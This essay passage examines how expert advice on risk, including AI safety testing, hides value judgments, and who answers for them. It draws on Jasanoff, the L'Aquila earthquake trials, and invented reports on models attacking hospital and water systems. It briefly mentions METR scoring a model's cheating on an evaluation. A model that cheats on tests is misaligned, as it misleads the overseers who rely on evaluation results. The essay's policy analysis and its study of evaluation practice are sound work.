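Much of this could have happened without any national style. Britain depends on the goodwill of American companies for access to their models, and hiring researchers those companies respect was a sensible way to get it. The EU can threaten to fine any company that sells there, so it needed experts who could support a legal decision.

Governments also use the agencies they already have. NIST had been writing voluntary technical standards for decades, so it was an obvious place for a new American institute for testing AI. This explains Britain's choice less well, because Britain has its own measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, but put its AI researchers in a ministry. The British may indeed trust people more than instruments, or Rishi Sunak may have wanted quick results before a summit and thought a ministry would be faster.

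Party politics explains recent changes better than culture does. Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute and gave it new duties within five months of the change of president. Americans can hardly have changed how they test expert claims in that time.

Governments also copy one another's institutions. Araujo and colleagues trace the British, American and Japanese institutes to the process that led to the Bletchley summit. All three were technical bodies inside government that worked mainly on safety tests and had no power to regulate. If national styles had decided their design, the institutes would probably have been less alike.

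It is also risky to infer what a public believes from what its government builds. The survey *Governing Artificial Intelligence (2026)* found that people in different countries had broadly similar preferences, tending to favour safety over innovation and public authority over self-regulation by companies. The American approach fitted these preferences worst, even among Americans. Jasanoff could rightly answer that people who want the same rules may still differ about whose evidence to believe, but we could then learn little about that difference from an institute's design.

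The institutes are probably similar mostly because they copied one another, and many of their differences probably come from where AI companies and existing agencies are located. Civic epistemology may be more useful for predicting how people will attack a body once it exists. Jasanoff wrote in 2005 that experts were accused of being captured by political interests far more regularly in the United States than in other democracies. Two decades later, David Sacks and others accused AI safety researchers of serving their donors' agenda. But journalists in Britain raised similar worries about Paul Christiano, so the countries differ only in degree.

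### Is a national style only a stereotype?

National character is easy to find in anything once one knows what to look for. Jasanoff begins her comparison with Diane Blood, a British widow who in 1997 won the right to take her dead husband's sperm abroad and try for a baby. The *Daily Telegraph*'s headline was "Widow wins fight to bear child of dead husband", which Jasanoff connects with the British love of family tragedy. The American-owned *Herald Tribune* wrote that Blood had won the right to "use spouse's sperm", which Jasanoff connects with American ideas about consumer rights.

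But if the two papers had swapped headlines, somebody could have explained that just as easily. A *Telegraph* headline about a right to use something would have shown a conservative paper's respect for property, and a *Tribune* headline about a widow fighting for her child would have been an American story about individual courage.

A related objection is that people in one country can treat two technologies in opposite ways. Issues in Science and Technology's *Regulatory diversity*, a review of *Designs on Nature*, notes that Americans seemed relaxed about genetically modified crops but worried about embryonic stem cell research, while Europeans were roughly the reverse. The reviewer adds that policymakers everywhere claimed the authority of science for whatever political line they had chosen. On that account, a national style is a way of presenting political choices that have already been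 made.

Jasanoff has a fairly good reply. Her theory is about how people test claims, so Americans can accept one technology and reject another while arguing over both in the same way. She also claims to find systematic differences across four issues (abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells, and modified crops and foods), which would be surprising if she were only inferring national character from headlines. Much of her evidence can also be checked, such as whether German statutes specify who sits on a committee.

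That defends Jasanoff's description better than her explanation, because she chose the issues and knew how they had turned out. The "prediction" from early 2023 has the same weakness, since anyone who makes it now knows what governments built. An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could show people in Britain, Germany and the United States the same finding about an AI model, presented at random as the view of a distinguished scientist, the agreed opinion of a mixed committee, or a set of published results that critics had failed to overturn. If Jasanoff is right, the scientist should be relatively most persuasive in Britain, the committee in Germany and the published results in the United States. If the same version were most persuasive in all three countries, an AI safety body could worry less about national styles.

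### One report for many publics

In *Cosmopolitan Knowledge* (2011), Jasanoff asks why strong agreement among climate scientists had not led to political agreement. She distinguishes agreement among scientists from public assent, which she thinks depends on whether people trust whoever speaks for science. The signs of trustworthiness vary by country, so a speaker who persuades people in one may look like a fraud in another. She accepts that the oil industry paid people to spread doubt, but doesn't think this explains everything. A simpler reason is that a government can believe every finding and still not want to pay for the remedy. Presenting the findings differently would not change that, nor would it have won over the United States at the UN, where it objected to the forum itself.

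An international panel could, with modest effort, publish its data and calculations for people who want to check them, and say who wrote each chapter and what they had worked on before. It could also explain how it chose its members and which viewpoints were missing. The UN panel already limits the number of members from any one country, which is a bit like a German committee that balances countries instead of interest groups. But nationality is a poor guide to viewpoint, since two computer scientists from different continents may agree about AI more with each other than either does with a trade unionist at home.

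The panel could not meet everyone's expectations, because some of them conflict. People used to open contest might want to read the members' arguments as well as their conclusions. But publishing the arguments could make members from authoritarian countries less willing to speak, and would spoil the private negotiation that a consensus-seeking committee depends on.

The panel could leave part of the work to national bodies. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which draws on Jasanoff, argues that people are more likely to accept AI rules when the reasons come in forms they already know. It recommends plain-language rulebooks, records of what has changed, and regular public forums. The same could apply to the panel's findings. Congress could hold a hearing at which opposing experts question the panel's authors, while a German committee that includes industry and unions could write an opinion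 on the same report.

Each country might keep only the findings it liked. To prevent this, national bodies could present the report in their own way but repeat its main numbers and confidence levels unchanged. The panel should also publish its evidence in countries where few people ask for it. Southwood's committee suited British expectations in 1989, which made its mistake easier to believe.

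## Who answers for a judgment presented as a finding

When experts turn out to be wrong, as Southwood's committee was about mad cow disease, somebody should have to explain why. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) defines *accountability* roughly as a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, and may face consequences. The forum may be a minister, a court, a parliament or a professional body. The consequences can be as mild as an awkward television interview, and somebody other than the forum may impose them. But if the actor could face no consequences, Bovens would say that it had only provided information.

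Accountability requires more than transparency. AISI's directors let the institute publish their letter to Andy Burnham, but that didn't oblige them to answer questions about the word "adequate". Accountability also differs from responsibility, although Bovens notes that French, German and Japanese have no separate word for accountability. A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless may be partly responsible for a lax limit on dioxin and never be asked about it. A minister may have to answer to Parliament for an official's mistake without having known about it.

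### Experts for the facts, politicians for the choice

People who favour a strict separation between science and politics can argue that it makes accountability possible:

1. A forum can hold people to account only for conduct that it can recognise as theirs.
2. If experts report findings and politicians choose what to do, everyone can see who did what.
3. Other scientists can judge whether a finding is accurate, while parliaments and voters can judge a choice.
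4. So separation makes each group answer to people who are able to judge it.

The first premise reflects what Bovens calls the "problem of many hands". A policy passes through so many committees and desks that outsiders can't tell who contributed what. The argument appeals mainly because of the third premise. Members of Parliament can't rerun AISI's hacking tests, and hacking experts have no special right to decide how many break-ins a country should tolerate.

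The second premise is the weak one, and critics of separation can build their own argument on its failure:

1. Some findings contain a value judgment, such as how much evidence to demand before reporting a danger.
2. Scientists who check such a finding for accuracy may not examine that judgment, because it isn't a factual error.
3. A politician who receives only the finding did not make the judgment and may not know that anybody did.
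4. So the experts can say that they only reported the facts, the politician can say that he only relied on them, and nobody has to defend the judgment.

A defender can reply that the minister answers for everything his department does. That gives Parliament somebody to blame, but it may not produce an explanation. A minister who has never heard of the judgment can apologise for it but can't say why anyone made it. The reply is stronger when he could easily have asked about the judgment. The critics' second premise also has exceptions, since scientists often criticise each other for using too few animals or too few attempts.

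Both sides may have reasons to leave the judgment where it is. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* describes three ways officials avoid blame. The first is to influence how people see a failure, through spin or by keeping quiet. The second is to give somebody else the formal responsibility. The third is to choose policies and procedures that expose them to little blame, such as following a fixed rule whatever the result. British ministers used the first when they said they were "following the science" during the pandemic. A government that lets a scientific institute announce all the unwelcome decisions may be using the second, and an institute that applies only a developer's own danger threshold may be using the third. None of these proves bad faith, because there can be good reasons for the same arrangements.

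Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish avoiding blame in advance from reacting to it after a failure. Careful wording can help an institute avoid blame in advance. If it writes "we found no evidence of danger", it has a defence ready if the danger turns out to be real, even if it didn't choose the words for that purpose. Hood thinks blaming has some benefits, since it can help establish who is responsible. Two people who accuse each other in public may both reveal things they would otherwise have kept quiet.

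### Reassurance in L'Aquila

The best-known attempt to hold scientific advisers to account took place in Italy. In Popular Science's *Should Scientists Be Held Legally Responsible for Their Results?* (2012), Sheila Jasanoff called it an extreme example but said it reminded her of the fallout over mad cow disease. She also said that it was not unreasonable in itself to scrutinize how scientists describe unlikely disasters.

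Small tremors had been shaking the city of L'Aquila since December 2008, with more than a hundred in March 2009 alone. A local technician, Gioacchino Giuliani, was alarming people with earthquake predictions based on radon gas. After a magnitude 4.1 tremor on 30 March, the national civil protection department called members of its scientific advisory body, the Major Risks Commission, to a meeting in the city the next day.

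Guido Bertolaso, the head of the department, had decided the purpose of the meeting beforehand. In a wiretapped telephone call, quoted by the American seismologist Thomas Jordan (2013) in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, he told a local official that it would be "more of a media operation", because "we want to reassure the public". He said the experts would say that a hundred tremors of magnitude 4 were better than silence, because they released energy. This theory is wrong, because by the standard formula relating magnitude to energy, a hundred such tremors release less than 4 per cent of the energy of one magnitude 6.3 earthquake.

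Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, who was not a seismologist, repeated the theory to journalists before the scientists met. He said that the scientific community saw "no danger" and that the situation looked favourable. The scientists then concluded that small tremors could not be considered "a sure predictor of a strong event". A local councillor thanked them for enabling her to "reassure" the public, according to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake*. Nobody, including De Bernardinis, corrected his statement at the press conference afterwards.

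Many families in L'Aquila customarily went outside after a strong tremor. Two struck on the night of 5 April, one shortly before 11 p.m. and one after midnight. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) tells the story of Vincenzo Vittorini, who remembered hearing that each shock made a big earthquake less likely, and persuaded his wife and daughter to stay indoors. At 3.32 a.m. a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people, including his wife and daughter, who died when their building collapsed.

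The scientists' conclusion was true, but Jordan says few seismologists would have thought it complete. He estimates that, a week before the earthquake, an alarm would have been more than a hundred times as likely to be false as correct, which puts the probability of a large earthquake below 1 per cent. But the tremors had raised that probability, perhaps as much as a hundredfold.

Under the rule for reporting a hazard, a 1 per cent probability justifies a warning only if a miss would be about a hundred times as bad as a false alarm. That makes it hard to justify evacuating a city. A few hours outside is much easier to justify for a family in an old building, because they would lose some sleep in a false alarm but could die in a miss. The scientists' answer didn't help with either decision. People take simple precautions without a *sure* predictor, so the word "sure" set a standard of evidence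 that suited some decisions much better than others.

### What the courts decided

In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted six scientists and De Bernardinis of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Many scientists protested that nobody can predict earthquakes. Billi agreed, but convicted the seven because he thought they had assessed the risk superficially and given the public incomplete and contradictory information. In his 943 pages of reasons, he also blamed them for taking a "conscious and uncritical" part in Bertolaso's media operation, according to Physics World.

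Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, explains that Billi treated the seven as a unit and attributed what any of them said at the meeting to all of them. Bovens calls this collective accountability. He thinks it is hard to reconcile with ordinary moral judgment, because it ignores differences in what each person did.

The appeal court considered the defendants one at a time and in November 2014 acquitted all six scientists. It found no evidence that the science of the day supported a different assessment. It also held that informing the public was not their job. They had understood that they were advising the department, and their invitation had not mentioned communication. One of them had given interviews, but he had said only that nobody could predict earthquakes, and no witness had stayed indoors because of him.

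The court upheld De Bernardinis's conviction in part, because he had made scientific claims without being an expert or waiting to hear from the experts. The judges also had to decide whether the reassurance had persuaded each victim to stay inside, and whether that person would otherwise still have been outdoors at 3.32. They convicted him over 13 deaths and acquitted him over 16 others, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. They gave him a two-year suspended sentence.

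The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, confirmed these results in 2015. Separate proceedings against Bertolaso ended in his acquittal. According to the Italian news agency AGI (2016), the judges found nothing criminal in his telephone call.

The appeal judgment came close to a model separation of responsibility. The scientists answered for the accuracy of their assessment, and the official, De Bernardinis, answered for what he told the public. This was fairer than the first judgment, and somebody was held to account. But no court punished anyone for holding a scientific meeting to reassure people, or for answering a question about certainty when residents needed to know about precautions. De Bernardinis testified that he hadn't known the energy theory was wrong and wouldn't have repeated it if he had. He and the scientists could therefore blame each other, since he had spoken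 before hearing them and they hadn't corrected him.

Pietrucci and Ceccarelli (2019), in *Scientist Citizens*, identify three moments when the scientists could have corrected the mistake: when somebody raised the theory at the meeting, when the local official showed that she had misunderstood them, and at the press conference. They blame the scientists' belief that their job ended with the analysis. Jordan, who chaired the international commission that Italy set up after the earthquake, draws the opposite lesson and wants the roles separated more clearly, with scientists regularly publishing probabilities and officials weighing the consequences of false alarms and missed earthquakes.

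These views are more compatible than either side suggests. A seismologist can tell an official that his statement is false without telling the city what to do. If the separation of advice from decision allows that correction, it would have addressed the energy theory, but not the word "sure".

A criminal trial was a poor way to settle this. The lawyer Domenico Notaro, writing in Amato, Amato and colleagues' *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (2017), thinks the case shows how badly criminal law handles failures of collective organisation, because courts have to look for a crime by an individual. An acquittal also doesn't mean that the advice was good. A parliamentary committee could ask broader questions. Three days after the convictions, an Italian deputy listed three problems at a hearing (Camera dei Deputati, 2012): how to communicate risk, how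 the commission should relate to the civil protection department, and who was responsible.

Jordan also feared that the prosecutions were teaching scientists to "keep their mouths shut". Pietrucci and Ceccarelli answer that the scientists got into trouble because they stayed silent. That is a fair reply about L'Aquila, but a scientist who fears prison might also refuse to advise at all, or warn about everything.

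### Ten failures and a hospital

Suppose AISI lets a new model attack a simulated hospital network ten times, and the model fails every time. AISI reports that it found "no evidence" that the model can take over such a network. The technology secretary does nothing, and the developer releases the model. Four months later, criminals use it to shut down several hospitals, and patients die.

AISI's report may have been accurate, but a model that sometimes succeeds can easily fail ten times in a row. AISI can say it never called the model safe, and the technology secretary can say the government's own experts had found no evidence of danger. Somebody still needs to explain why ten attempts were enough, and why AISI didn't state in the report how little ten failures prove. The table shows who could ask for that explanation if the same thing happened with AISI, the UN panel or the EU panel.

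| Forum | UK | UN | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political body | Select committees question ministers and officials, and a minister may have to resign | The General Assembly can decline to reappoint panel members | The European Parliament questions the Commission and can dismiss all of it |
| Requests for documents | Freedom of Information Act | No comparable law | A right of access, with exceptions |
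| Auditors | National Audit Office | Board of Auditors | European Court of Auditors |
| Courts | Judicial review and claims for damages | The UN has immunity from national courts | The EU courts |

In Britain, a parliamentary committee could call both the technology secretary and AISI's directors within weeks. But by convention civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers. A director could explain why AISI stopped at ten attempts, but would find it awkward to say that the minister had misread the report. The committee also has to think of inviting the right people. MPs questioned Burnham about his AI accord without hearing from AISI's directors.

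Because AISI is part of a government department, a journalist could request the test records and its emails with the minister. The department could refuse on grounds of national security, commercial confidentiality or the need for private policy advice, though it would usually have to weigh these against the public interest. Anything from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, is exempt regardless of the public interest. GCHQ includes the National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design of AISI's Zero Energy range, so some of the most useful records about a hacking test could be especially hard to get.

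The National Audit Office could ask whether AISI had spent its money well, and might find that another 20 attempts would have cost very little. But it can't legally question the merits of the government's policy objectives. If ministers had told AISI to avoid alarming people about useful products, the auditors could report how AISI had carried out that policy but not whether the policy was wise.

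The patients' families could sue, but English courts rarely make a public body pay for failing to protect people from someone else's crime. The families would have a better case if the body had made the danger worse, for example if a hospital had dropped a precaution because of AISI's report. The L'Aquila prosecutors relied on a similar argument, that people had given up a habit that might have saved them.

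A public inquiry would probably get the fullest explanation. It can demand emails and question scientists under oath, as the COVID-19 inquiry did. But the modeller John Edmunds gave evidence more than three years after the decisions he described, and a British inquiry cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability.

If the UN panel had written the same sentence, each government would answer at home for relying on it. Reporters have already asked the panel's co-chairs some questions, at the launch of its first report. Bovens would count this as informal accountability, since a bad answer could have damaged the co-chairs' reputations. But the reporters couldn't demand the panel's drafts, and the Dialogue in Geneva scheduled one hour for the report. The Assembly can replace the members when their three-year terms end, but a government that dislikes the panel's politics could use that power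 as easily as one that has found a mistake.

In the EU, the corresponding failure would be an alert that the scientific panel never sent. The AI Act requires the panel to give reasons when it sends an alert but not when it decides against one, so there might be no document to examine. The European Parliament could press the commissioner in charge, but its formal power is to dismiss the whole Commission, and it is unlikely to do that over one missed warning. The European Ombudsman could investigate poor administration and recommend changes but couldn't impose them.

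A developer that thought the Commission had fined it unfairly could ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel the fine. Patients harmed by a model that the Commission had not acted against would find it much harder to sue the Commission, because the Act generally lets it choose whether to use its powers.

The same problem of many hands has already come up in the United States, over the suspension of Anthropic's models. Jeffrey Kessler defended the decision and members of Congress could question him, but he had not made the assessment behind it. He named CAISI as the assessor, and CAISI could not publish its account of the assessment.

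Forums that punish false alarms and missed dangers unequally can also change the advice. An adviser who expects a lawsuit from a developer after a false alarm, and nothing after a missed danger, has a reason to demand more evidence before warning anyone. After the convictions in L'Aquila, an Italian seismologist had a reason to warn on less evidence. Either adviser might weigh the two errors by their personal consequences, and would not have to disclose this in the report.

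## Ways of making value judgments visible

Several reforms could make the value judgments in expert advice easier to notice and question. Governments have tried most of them in other fields, though the experiments mostly concern telling people what scientists value and attaching fixed words to probabilities.

### Say which values you used

Scientists could state their value judgments next to their findings. Elliott and Resnik (2014), in *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values*, argued for this during a dispute over how the European Commission should regulate hormone-disrupting chemicals. They thought it unrealistic to keep value judgments out of research that informs policy.

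Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on which treatments the health service should pay for. In 2005 it published guidelines on the social value judgments its committees should use, including when they could take a patient's age into account. With these guidelines, a patient who lost access to a drug could at least find out which principle was involved.

People may trust scientists less for admitting that they have values. *Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) reports two online experiments that tested this with American adults. Participants saw a slide from a talk by an invented scientist about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastics. In one experiment the scientist said whether BPA harms people, and in the other he recommended more or less regulation. Some slides also said that either economic growth or public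 health should be a top national priority. Participants then rated their trust in the scientist from 1 to 7.

| What the slide said | Change in trust when Spence assessed the science (494 people) | Change in trust when he recommended a policy (482 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth is a priority, compared with no statement of values | −0.89 | −1.05 |
| Public health is a priority, compared with no statement of values | −0.46 | −0.27 (could be chance) |
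| BPA is harmful, or needs more regulation, compared with the opposite | +1.33 | +1.46 |

No group trusted Spence significantly more because he had stated his values, even when the group shared those values. People who put public health first trusted him 0.92 points less if he declared the same priority and then concluded that BPA was harmful. They may have suspected that his values had biased his conclusion.

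Other researchers repeated the first experiment in October 2021, with 988 people and a better-tested rating scale, and got a different result. Spence scored 4.94 on average when he stated his values and 5.05 when he didn't. The estimated penalty was 0.12 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a penalty of 0.28 to a gain of 0.04. The same method gave a penalty of 0.52 on the 2015 data, so the change in statistics doesn't explain the different results. The researchers suggest that the pandemic may have got people used to scientists who speak up for public health. Their sample had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, and BPA doesn't divide Americans much.

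An average can also hide opposite reactions. In the experiment reported in *When research is me-search* (2021), participants read about a researcher with a personal stake in veganism. That stake raised trust in the researcher among people who liked veganism and lowered it among people who disliked it, so average trust barely changed. An AI safety body might get a similar result if it told a divided public what its staff believe about human extinction.

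Judging from these studies, scientists who state their values probably lose little trust when the topic is uncontroversial and perhaps more when it is contentious. But Spence stated a general political priority, which has little to do with how one interprets a study of BPA. An AI tester would need to state a more specific judgment, such as "We counted partial break-ins as failures." That sounds less like an admission of bias, and these experiments don't show how people would react to it.

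They also show why trust alone is a poor goal. Spence gained more trust by finding harm than he lost by stating his values, so an institute that wanted only trust would report more dangers. It might also choose which values to mention. *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors* (2025), a study of how Americans responded to a scientist developing medical AI, advises scientists to share their altruistic motives rather than their credentials. That may win people over, but a reader who wants to check a finding also needs to know about the unflattering judgments.

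### Show the answer under other judgments

Publishing results under alternative judgments lets readers who disagree with a stated judgment see whether it affected the result. METR did this when it scored GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in three ways and published all three results.

The method has had a longer test in American climate policy. In 2016 a US government working group estimated the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020. Most of this damage lies far in the future, so the estimate depends heavily on the discount rate, which sets how much less a dollar of harm counts for each year it is delayed. In 2007 dollars, the group's average estimates were $12 at a rate of 5 per cent, $42 at 3 per cent and $62 at 2.5 per cent. Economists can partly infer the right rate from how people save and invest, but they also have to judge how much the welfare of future generations matters.

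The next administration used discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent and counted only damage inside the United States, which brought the estimates down to a few dollars. Publishing the calculation hadn't protected the original figures, but anyone could see that the new ones were lower mostly because they gave less weight to future harm and to harm abroad, not because of a discovery about the climate.

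The main drawback of reporting a result for every combination of value judgments is clutter. A test with four disputed judgments and three reasonable options for each has 81 possible results, and a minister given 81 numbers may choose the one he likes. Showing only the judgments that would change a decision is more useful, but the institute then has to guess which decisions people are considering.

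### Put numbers beside the words

Confidence terms with fixed meanings are supposed to stop scientists and officials from reading the same word differently. The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability above 66 per cent and "very likely" as one above 90. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the terms that way. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences taken or adapted from a 2007 IPCC report and asked what range of probabilities its authors had meant.

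One group could look up the official definitions at any time by clicking a button, but only 4 of its 67 members gave ranges for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90 per cent. In the group without the definitions, 2 of 65 did. The test was strict, because an answer of "85 to 95 per cent" counted as only partly right. However, about half of each group gave ranges for "very unlikely" that lay entirely outside the official range.

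*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports on a later survey that collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. People in every sample took the IPCC's probability terms to mean something closer to 50 per cent than intended. They understood the terms better when the sentence included the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The paper recommends always printing the numbers and letting authors give a narrower range when the evidence allows it.

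He also wants to move the boundaries to fit how people normally use the words. British and Australian readers' estimates agreed with the IPCC's definitions about 26 per cent of the time, and with boundaries based on American usage about 40 per cent. Most estimates would still fall outside the new boundaries, so the numbers matter more than where the boundaries are set.

Printing numbers beside terms such as "likely" takes almost no effort, and it would also help people who read reports from several organisations. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, adapts the IPCC's scale, and *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares both scales with NATO's. A 95 per cent chance is "likely" on the IPCC's scale, where the term covers chances up to 100 per cent, but not on the other two, where it stops at 90.

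However, a confidence term can also hide a value judgment. In 2010, after critics found that an IPCC report had wrongly said Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chairman asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, to review how the panel worked. The review, *Climate Change Assessments* (2010), found that IPCC authors had expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence and in others that were too vague to refute. It recommended that authors explain how they arrived at each rating and give probabilities only when they have enough evidence. An AI institute that says it has "high confidence" that a model is safe should likewise explain what would have lowered its confidence to medium.

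### Let disagreement show

The InterAcademy Council also wanted the IPCC's review editors to make sure reports reflected genuine controversies. Britain's Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees, which the government first issued in 2001, has a similar rule. A committee should not hide different views to reach unanimity, and its advice should reflect any significant disagreement among members. According to Bommasani, IPCC reports can describe alternative interpretations and attach dissenting comments.

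The UN panel states in its disclaimer that no member is expected to endorse every point. For each main conclusion, it could publish a count, such as "31 of 40 members agreed", with a sentence on why the others didn't. It could withhold their names, which would help protect members whose governments might punish them for their answers.

When a report records dissent, a government that dislikes a finding can quote the one member who rejected it. Stating how many members dissented helps, because readers can then tell whether it was one of 40 or 15 of 40. But the count can also mislead if 35 of the 40 know little about the subject and have followed the five who do.

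### Ask in writing and answer in writing

A minister could make some of the value judgments instead of the institute. Before a test begins, he could write, "Treat a missed attack on a hospital as 20 times as bad as a false alarm." Under the reporting rule, AISI would then know when to warn him, and Parliament could ask him why he chose 20. The European Food Safety Authority already prints the question it received, and the background the requester supplied, at the front of its opinions. Gottstein and Matz add that advisers who recommend a policy need to know the government's goal and the limits on how the government may reach it.

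Whoever writes the question can also keep an awkward answer out of the report by not asking for it. Gottstein and Matz complain that official committees often settle for answering clear-cut questions, and in many cases have no authority to answer ones that nobody asked. Politicians may not ask about a problem because they have not recognised it or do not expect it to help them win the next election. Written questions therefore need a rule that lets the advisers add their own questions and publish both lists.

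A government can also have a duty to reply to its advisers. Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, ministers must respond each year to a progress report from the independent Climate Change Committee. If they set a limit on emissions that differs from the committee's recommendation, they must publish their reasons. Elected politicians still make the decision, because the act doesn't require them to agree with the committee.

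Britain adopted a weaker duty after a dispute over drug policy. In October 2009 the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt as chair of the government's drugs advisory council. Ministers had tightened the law on cannabis against the council's advice, and Nutt had then publicly argued that cannabis was less harmful than alcohol and tobacco. Johnson said that an adviser could not also campaign against government policy. The government then adopted principles under which ministers should explain their decisions publicly, particularly when they don't follow scientific advice. Such an explanation would have made it easier to see whether Johnson and Nutt disagreed about the harm from cannabis or about what the law should do.

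When a body makes no recommendations, the duty to reply should require ministers to state which findings they accept and how much risk they have decided to tolerate. The UN's Global Dialogue could ask governments for the same statement. A government that tires of writing replies may, however, appoint advisers who avoid inconvenient findings.

### Publish the advice and the interests

Gottstein and Matz want governments to publish whom they asked for advice, how they obtained it, what the advisers recommended and how politicians reacted. The British code similarly expects committees to be open about their work and to keep a register of members' interests. The IPCC adopted its first conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders and authors in 2011, after the InterAcademy Council recommended one.

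Some evidence suggests that people want this information. *Signaling the trustworthiness of science* reports a 2019 telephone survey of 1,253 American adults, in which 63 per cent said that disclosure of funders matters when they decide whether to believe a study, and 68 per cent said the same about openness with data and methods. Only 7 per cent of the people contacted took part, so the respondents may have been unusually interested. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* reports another American survey, in which 70 per cent expected scientists not to publish a finding that ran against the interests of the organisation behind the study. An institute that has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests has a particular reason to publish everything it safely can.

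Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, and may even make the advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain and two colleagues, describes an experiment in which volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was high. Advisers exaggerated more when the volunteers had learned about this incentive, and the volunteers didn't discount the advice enough. Perhaps the advisers felt they had given fair warning. A scientist with shares in an AI company should therefore sell them or leave the evaluation to someone else, rather than just declare the shares.

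### Ask the people who bear the risk

Experts can state the value judgments they have made, but other people may be better placed to make them. In 2002 NICE set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public to advise it on social values. Most members thought NICE should sometimes spend more than usual to save an identifiable person in immediate danger. NICE decided against this, but people could at least see who had disagreed with whom, and about what.

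For AI, an institute could ask a panel of hospital staff and patients how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one serious attack. They know what happens on a ward when the computers are shut down as a precaution, and a hacking expert may not. Such panels take months and cost money, and the organisers can influence the answer through their choice of speakers. Panels also work better for a national health service than for a model used worldwide.

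*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to try making value judgments visible. In its survey of 71,922 people, 78 per cent thought scientists were qualified to do important research, but only 42 per cent thought they paid attention to other people's views. Scientists might therefore improve their reputation more by listening than by further proving their competence, although the survey can't show this.

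In the same survey, only 23 per cent of respondents disagreed that scientists should actively advocate particular policies, and 21 per cent disagreed that they should be more involved in making policy. About a quarter took no side on such questions. Conservatives and people on the right were less supportive of scientists taking these roles.

These answers are a problem for anyone who defends strict separation on the grounds that the public expects it. But the survey asked about scientists in general, including historians and psychologists, and its online samples probably included too many educated people in some countries. People who want scientists to argue openly for policies may also still object to a policy preference hidden in a test result.

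### Attacks and blind spots

A company that dislikes a finding could use a published list of value judgments to choose what to attack, and a small institute might spend months defending choices that nobody would otherwise have noticed. The institute can protect itself to some extent by publishing its rules for counting successes before a test starts. Hidden judgments also attract attacks once people suspect them, as American regulators found when critics accused them of building caution into their numbers. When the judgments are public, the dispute is at least about the judgments themselves, and a developer that says AISI worries too much about missed dangers has to say how many it would accept.

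A more serious objection is that experts can disclose only the judgments they notice. When everyone in a laboratory has the same training, a shared judgment can look like a fact, as the 5 per cent significance level does to many researchers. A disclosure that lists three judgments may even mislead readers into thinking there were only three.

No list of value judgments will be complete, but outsiders can add to it. A second team with different assumptions and some of the people a mistake would hurt could read the results. The institute could also title the list "judgments we noticed", which is accurate and would encourage readers to look for more.

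### One finding, before and after

Suppose an institute publishes this invented finding about a new model:

> Model K poses no significant risk to water supplies. In 20 attempts, it failed to take control of a simulated treatment works. Its safeguards are adequate for release.

The reader can't see what standard the testers used for "significant" and "adequate", or what they counted as having "failed". The institute could have written this instead:

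| Label | Text |
|---|---|
| Observation | In 20 attempts with its safeguards on, Model K never took control of the works. In 6 attempts it locked the billing records. |
| Limit of the test | If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, this excludes success rates above about 14 per cent, with one-sided 95 per cent confidence. |
| Judgment: what counts as success | We counted only control of the pumps, because the minister asked about drinking water. If we had counted locked records too, there would have been 6 successes. |
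| Judgment: when to stop | More attempts would have delayed this report. Another 40 without success would have lowered the 14 per cent limit to about 5 per cent. |
| Estimate | We think it unlikely (10–33 per cent) that skilled criminals will use this model to take control of a real works within a year. This rests on our experience as well as the test. Two of our nine testers put the chance above 50 per cent. |
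| Judgment: when to warn | The minister told us in writing to treat a missed attack as 10 times as bad as a false alarm. On that basis we warn when the chance is above about 9 per cent, so we are warning water companies. If the two errors were equally bad, we would not. |
| Interests | The developer lent us the model and read a draft. It asked for no changes. |
| Left to others | Whether the developer should release the model, and how strong its safeguards need to be. |

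The same observations now lead to a warning instead of a reassurance. A water company can see that the warning depends on the minister's choice of 10 and ask him to defend that choice. A criminologist can challenge the estimate without disputing the test.

The new version is several times as long as the old one, so a busy official will shorten it. The institute should write the short version itself and keep the most important judgment: "Model K did not take control of the works in 20 attempts, but we are warning water companies because the minister has asked us to be cautious."

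The testers' report still contains unlabelled judgments. It lists the fact that the model's safeguards were on under "observation", although leaving them on was a choice. The testers also chose to begin the simulated attack with a computer. An engineer at a real treatment works might ask why, since it would be easier to phone the night shift and ask for a password.
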